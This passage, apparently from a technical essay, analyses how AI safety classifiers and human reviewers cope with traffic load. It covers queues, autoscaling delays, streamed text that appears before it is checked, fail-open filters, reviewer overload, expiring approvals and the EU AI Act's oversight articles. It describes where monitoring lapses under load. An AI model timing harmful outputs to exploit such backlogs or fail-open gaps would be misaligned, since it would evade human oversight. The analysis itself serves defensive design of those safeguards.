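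In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight hospitals, commonly used cut-offs lost up to 40% of the best cut-off's benefit. When each algorithm used its best cut-off, a less accurate one could outperform a more accurate one by up to 22.8%, because overall accuracy includes performance at cut-offs that the hospital would never use. For a safety cascade, this suggests judging a first stage by how many harmful requests it catches when it forwards only the share f of requests that the second stage can handle.

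The rule is simpler in a cascade because only forwarded requests compete for the second stage. The operator should forward the riskiest requests, up to about the number the second stage can handle. If more are forwarded and handled in order of arrival, mildly suspicious requests could displace very suspicious ones.

### Add slots

Adding slots reduces utilisation without changing how the system treats any request. At 120 requests a second, the example classifier needs 24 slots to keep blocking below 0.1% with no queue, or 18 slots with a queue of ten places. In normal traffic, the 18 slots would be busy only 44% of the time, so the operator pays for idle hardware to be ready for a surge.

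Automatic scaling avoids some of that expense by starting new slots when traffic rises, but the slots take time to become available. Wang and Rachev contrast cloud computers, which an operator can add in seconds, with teams of analysts, which take much longer to expand. A classifier that is a language model may fall in between, since it needs a free graphics processor and has to load its weights before the first check.

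In heavy traffic, the backlog grows by 20 requests a second until the new slots start. The table's figures hold if the queue has room for all of these requests and the operator then adds five slots. With those slots, the classifier can complete 150 checks a second, and 120 requests arrive in that time.

| Delay before new slots start | Backlog by then | Wait for the newest request | Time to clear the backlog |
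| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 200 requests | 2 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 12 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | 1 minute | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

A two-second time limit, like Cloudflare's, leaves only about ten seconds to add capacity before requests begin to time out. If scaling takes a minute, about 1,000 requests will time out in the meantime. The operator can keep enough spare slots for the surges it expects and use scaling for longer ones, or it can raise the first stage's cut-off until the new slots are ready.

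The scaling software also needs a good signal. Request rate, processor utilisation and the number of attempts can all be misleading, for the reasons given earlier. A queue that keeps growing shows more directly that requests are arriving faster than the classifier can finish them. New slots won't help if the queue is growing because of a software fault that they share with the old ones.

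## When can review happen later, and how long can it wait?

An operator can also let a response or action go ahead and check it afterwards. The user then never waits for a verdict, but some or all of the harm may happen before the check. A backlog lengthens the time during which a problem goes unnoticed.

In the example, after ten minutes of heavy traffic, 12,000 outputs are unchecked and the newest must wait two minutes for review. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, the backlog contains about 12 harmful outputs, which people may already be using. An account that sends one harmful request a second could receive about 120 answers before the first verdict led to its suspension.

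Late checking lets an operator make use of quiet periods. When traffic to a classifier that can handle 100 requests a second alternated between 40 and 120 a second, a queue with a hundred places turned away 12.5% of requests. Outputs that have already gone out can wait in storage, so the queue can be far longer. If each busy period lasts five minutes, the backlog peaks at 6,000 outputs, the longest wait is a minute, and the classifier catches up within 100 seconds of the traffic falling, so every output is checked. If traffic stays at 120 a second, the delay grows by 12 minutes every hour, and the operator eventually has to leave one output in six unchecked.

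How much a delay matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an agent publishes a private file by mistake, and strangers download it at random, once every ten minutes on average. A check after two minutes is too late to prevent the first download 18% of the time, and a check after 12 minutes is too late 70% of the time. If the agent instead emails the file to the wrong person, any check after the email arrives is too late.

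A late verdict can still stop the agent from repeating the action. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, an audit that slowed the agent after it exceeded a soft limit cut such overruns by 89.5% compared with a system that only enforced coded rules. Besanson attributes the improvement to having a planned response at that point, not to any special property of SARC.

### Text that appears before its check

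Most chat services stream a response, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. The service can hold each piece until the classifier has checked it, or show the piece at once and cut the response off if the classifier flags it. AWS offers both modes and holds the text by default, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the other mode, users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes, and AWS can't mask personal information.

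Microsoft offers the same choice on Azure OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) at first limited the faster mode to approved customers because some harmful text might get through. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, any customer can now turn it on. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and calls the brief appearance of such text "expected behavior". It recommends that applications delete the text from the screen when the signal arrives.

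In a sample from Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song. The filter stops the response for reproducing protected material, and its signal refers to 991 characters that the service has already sent. An adult reading 250 words a minute would need about 40 seconds to read them, so an application that deletes them promptly may remove most of them unread, but software that receives the response directly has all 991 characters at once.

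The guarantee presumably holds only while the filter keeps up. Azure lets text through when a check doesn't finish, so in an overload, text that would otherwise be checked after a delay of 1,000 characters could go unchecked.

Holding the text doesn't always prevent a leak either. Kong, which makes gateway software, sells a plugin that connects applications to Google's Model Armor. The plugin buffers streamed responses before checking them, but Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that unsafe content "may appear briefly" before the plugin ends the response.

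The size of the pieces also affects the classifier's load. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, which covers its agent service, gives a default of one check every 50 characters. A 2,000-character response then needs 40 checks, so two responses a second would produce the example's normal traffic of 80 checks a second. With 500-character pieces, the same responses need only eight checks a second, although each check takes longer. Larger pieces may also delay enforcement, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*.

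If the service holds each piece, larger pieces also delay the first words on the screen. After that, a person takes about 12 seconds to read a piece of 300 characters, so they may not notice if the next one waits a second in the classifier's queue. Holding the text may therefore disrupt human readers less than you would expect from the documentation's comparison of delays.

### Three reviewers and a ten-minute window

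Some decisions go to human reviewers, who take minutes where a classifier takes milliseconds, so a small increase in cases can create a long queue. In SARC, these reviewers are the servers in an M/M/c queue with unlimited waiting room. The Erlang-C formula gives the mean wait, and its arrival rate must include cases from every agent that shares the reviewers.

Besanson compares this mean wait with the action's *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the mean wait exceeds the window, Besanson considers human review too slow to work. The organisation then has to add reviewers, change which cases it sends to them, or block that type of action. When no reviewer can answer within the window, SARC denies the action.

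In one of Besanson's examples, the system holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds for review. If the reviewer says no, the agent looks for another plan. If nobody answers in time, SARC's algorithm ends the agent's whole run, so a missed deadline can disrupt the agent's work more than a refusal.

Now suppose three reviewers take four minutes per case on average. Together they can handle 45 cases an hour, and they receive 40. The offered load is 40 × 4/60 = 2.67 erlangs, and by Erlang-C 79.8% of cases have to wait. The mean wait is

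0.798/(45 − 40) hours = 9.6 minutes

That is just inside a window of ten minutes, so the queue passes Besanson's test. But the share of cases that wait longer than ten minutes is

0.798 × e^(−5/6) = 35%

More than a third of the cases miss the window even though the mean wait is below it. The mean wait also excludes review time, but Besanson's deadline is for a decision. With four minutes of review added, half of the cases have no decision after ten minutes.

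| Cases an hour | Reviewers | Mean wait | Wait over 10 minutes if every case stays in the queue | Time out if cases leave after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 26 seconds | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 3 | 1.8 minutes | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 3 | 9.6 minutes | 35% | 5.6% |
| 40 | 4 | 1.1 minutes | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 54 | 3 | keeps growing | nearly all, eventually | 19% |

The mean waits assume that every case stays in the queue. The last two columns differ because SARC's denials shorten the queue, as timeouts did for the classifier. When reviewers check actions that have already happened, every case stays until someone reads it, and at 40 cases an hour 35% reach a reviewer after the window has closed. When the system holds actions and denies them after ten minutes, only 5.6% are denied before a reviewer gets to them. These figures count only the wait for a reviewer, and some more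 cases would time out during the review.

An organisation that wants fewer than 5% of cases to wait beyond the window should therefore base its intake limit on that percentage rather than on the mean wait. With three reviewers, the limit would be about 31 cases an hour, compared with 40 if it used the mean wait.

"Reversibility window" is also an odd name for a time limit on held actions. An unsent purchase order doesn't need to be reversed, and holding it for an hour instead of ten minutes delays the business but doesn't cause a mistaken purchase. The window matters much more for an action that has already happened. Denying such an action after ten minutes achieves nothing. The closest equivalent is to reverse it automatically before the window closes, which works only if software can reverse it.

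SARC can also shorten the queue by giving the agent's planner the rules, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a reviewer. Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the number of cases helps more than adding staff. In the example, halving the cases cuts the mean wait to 26 seconds, while adding a fourth reviewer cuts it to 68 seconds. Doubling the staff to six would cut it to four to five seconds, but would cost much more.

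Besanson also suggests tightening the rule so that cases reach a reviewer earlier, but acknowledges that this sends more cases to the reviewers and lengthens their queue. The change helps only if the time gained from the earlier warning exceeds the added wait in the queue.

### Review load that keeps growing

The queueing model assumes that reviewers work at the same pace however many cases are waiting, but people under pressure can work faster by checking less. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid. The queue for human review can therefore stay short while reviewers barely check the cases, so short waiting times are not evidence of careful review.

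Naito looks at institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito's condition for meaningful review is

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. This is the same as keeping utilisation at or below 1. In the example, 40 cases of four minutes need 160 of the 180 reviewer-minutes in an hour.

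If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays this by only 2.6 years. The three reviewers above would reach their limit in a little over five months, and adding a fourth would delay that by 13 months. Slowing the growth helps much more, so Naito proposes limiting the load that institutions accept for review.

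Flow-by-Flow scores each submission's load from features that software can count, such as claims, pages and references. The institution accepts submissions up to a cap on the total load, and the rest go through a separate pathway. In Naito's version, submitters on that pathway must wait, and the delay is tied to their identity. Nobody judges the content at this stage, because an AI judge might make the errors that the review is meant to catch, and a human judge would use up the time that the cap protects.

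In simulations, load exceeded capacity a median of three years later with this design than with added reviewers alone. Naito assumed the parameter ranges rather than measuring them, and the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the design's effect on load faded within about six years. The waiting pathway also raises privacy and fairness questions, and Naito accepts that well-resourced submitters can pay to avoid it.

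The proposal is less relevant to a company that runs its own agents, because such a company can limit how many tasks it starts, as with the cap on the main model's responses, and doesn't need to deter anyone.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval that was correct when the reviewer gave it may be wrong by the time the agent acts, because the agent may have changed the recipient of a payment or another task may have spent the budget. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) proposes a signed pass that approves one exact action, works once and soon expires. Just before the action, a trusted program reconstructs the final request, and a gate checks that the request matches the pass and that the pass is still valid and unused. If anything has changed, the action needs a new review or doesn't happen.

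Wang tested the design with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's cloud. When the system obtained the pass in advance, the last step before the upload took at most about 10 to 11 ms in 95% of cases. When it asked for approval at that step, the 95% limit was between 25 and 334 ms, depending on how many uploads ran at once. But the whole process took longer with advance approval. With one upload at a time, it averaged 4.3 seconds instead of 0.05, because the prepared uploads waited in a batch. Advance approval therefore saves time only if the action has to wait anyway, as with a report scheduled for release in the evening.

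A matching pass proves that the request is unchanged, but circumstances may have changed since the approval. For example, an unchanged payment order still matches even if the supplier has since gone bankrupt. Wang also notes that two regional databases that don't share records could each accept a copy of the same pass.

Expired approvals also add to the reviewers' work. Suppose one approval in ten expires before use and comes back for another review. Reviewers then receive about 44.4 cases an hour instead of 40, close to their limit of 45, and the mean wait rises from 9.6 minutes to about an hour and three quarters. A short expiry time makes each action safer, but reviewers who are already busy may not be able to keep up with the repeat reviews.

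### What the EU AI Act requires

Besanson presents SARC's reviewer queue as a way to meet Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

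The European Commission's *Article 15* allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". It doesn't require fail-safe plans or specify whether a system should pass or refuse a request when a check fails.

Neither article applies yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, law enforcement and access to essential services, they apply from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. The reasons given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026,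 only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

Many of the systems discussed so far would fall outside both articles even then. Annex III doesn't list general chat services or company purchasing, which is the subject of Besanson's example. The organisation, not the Act, sets the limits of €50,000 and 600 seconds in that example.

Besanson argues that if a system allows an action because no reviewer is free, oversight disappears under load, which is the opposite of what Article 14 requires. The argument has some force, because a power to override means little if nobody can use it in time. But it goes further than the text of Article 14, which sets no deadline for reviewers and has no general rule for what happens when they don't answer. Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, which suggests that some oversight can take place afterwards. Besanson acknowledges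 that legal scholars disagree about how to turn the Act into concrete obligations, and that following SARC doesn't establish compliance.

Article 14 contains one rule that works like a default denial. When a system identifies someone by remote biometrics, such as face recognition at a distance, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the reviewers are overloaded, the organisation has to wait. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, the Act leaves more room to decide which actions need approval first and which a person can review later.
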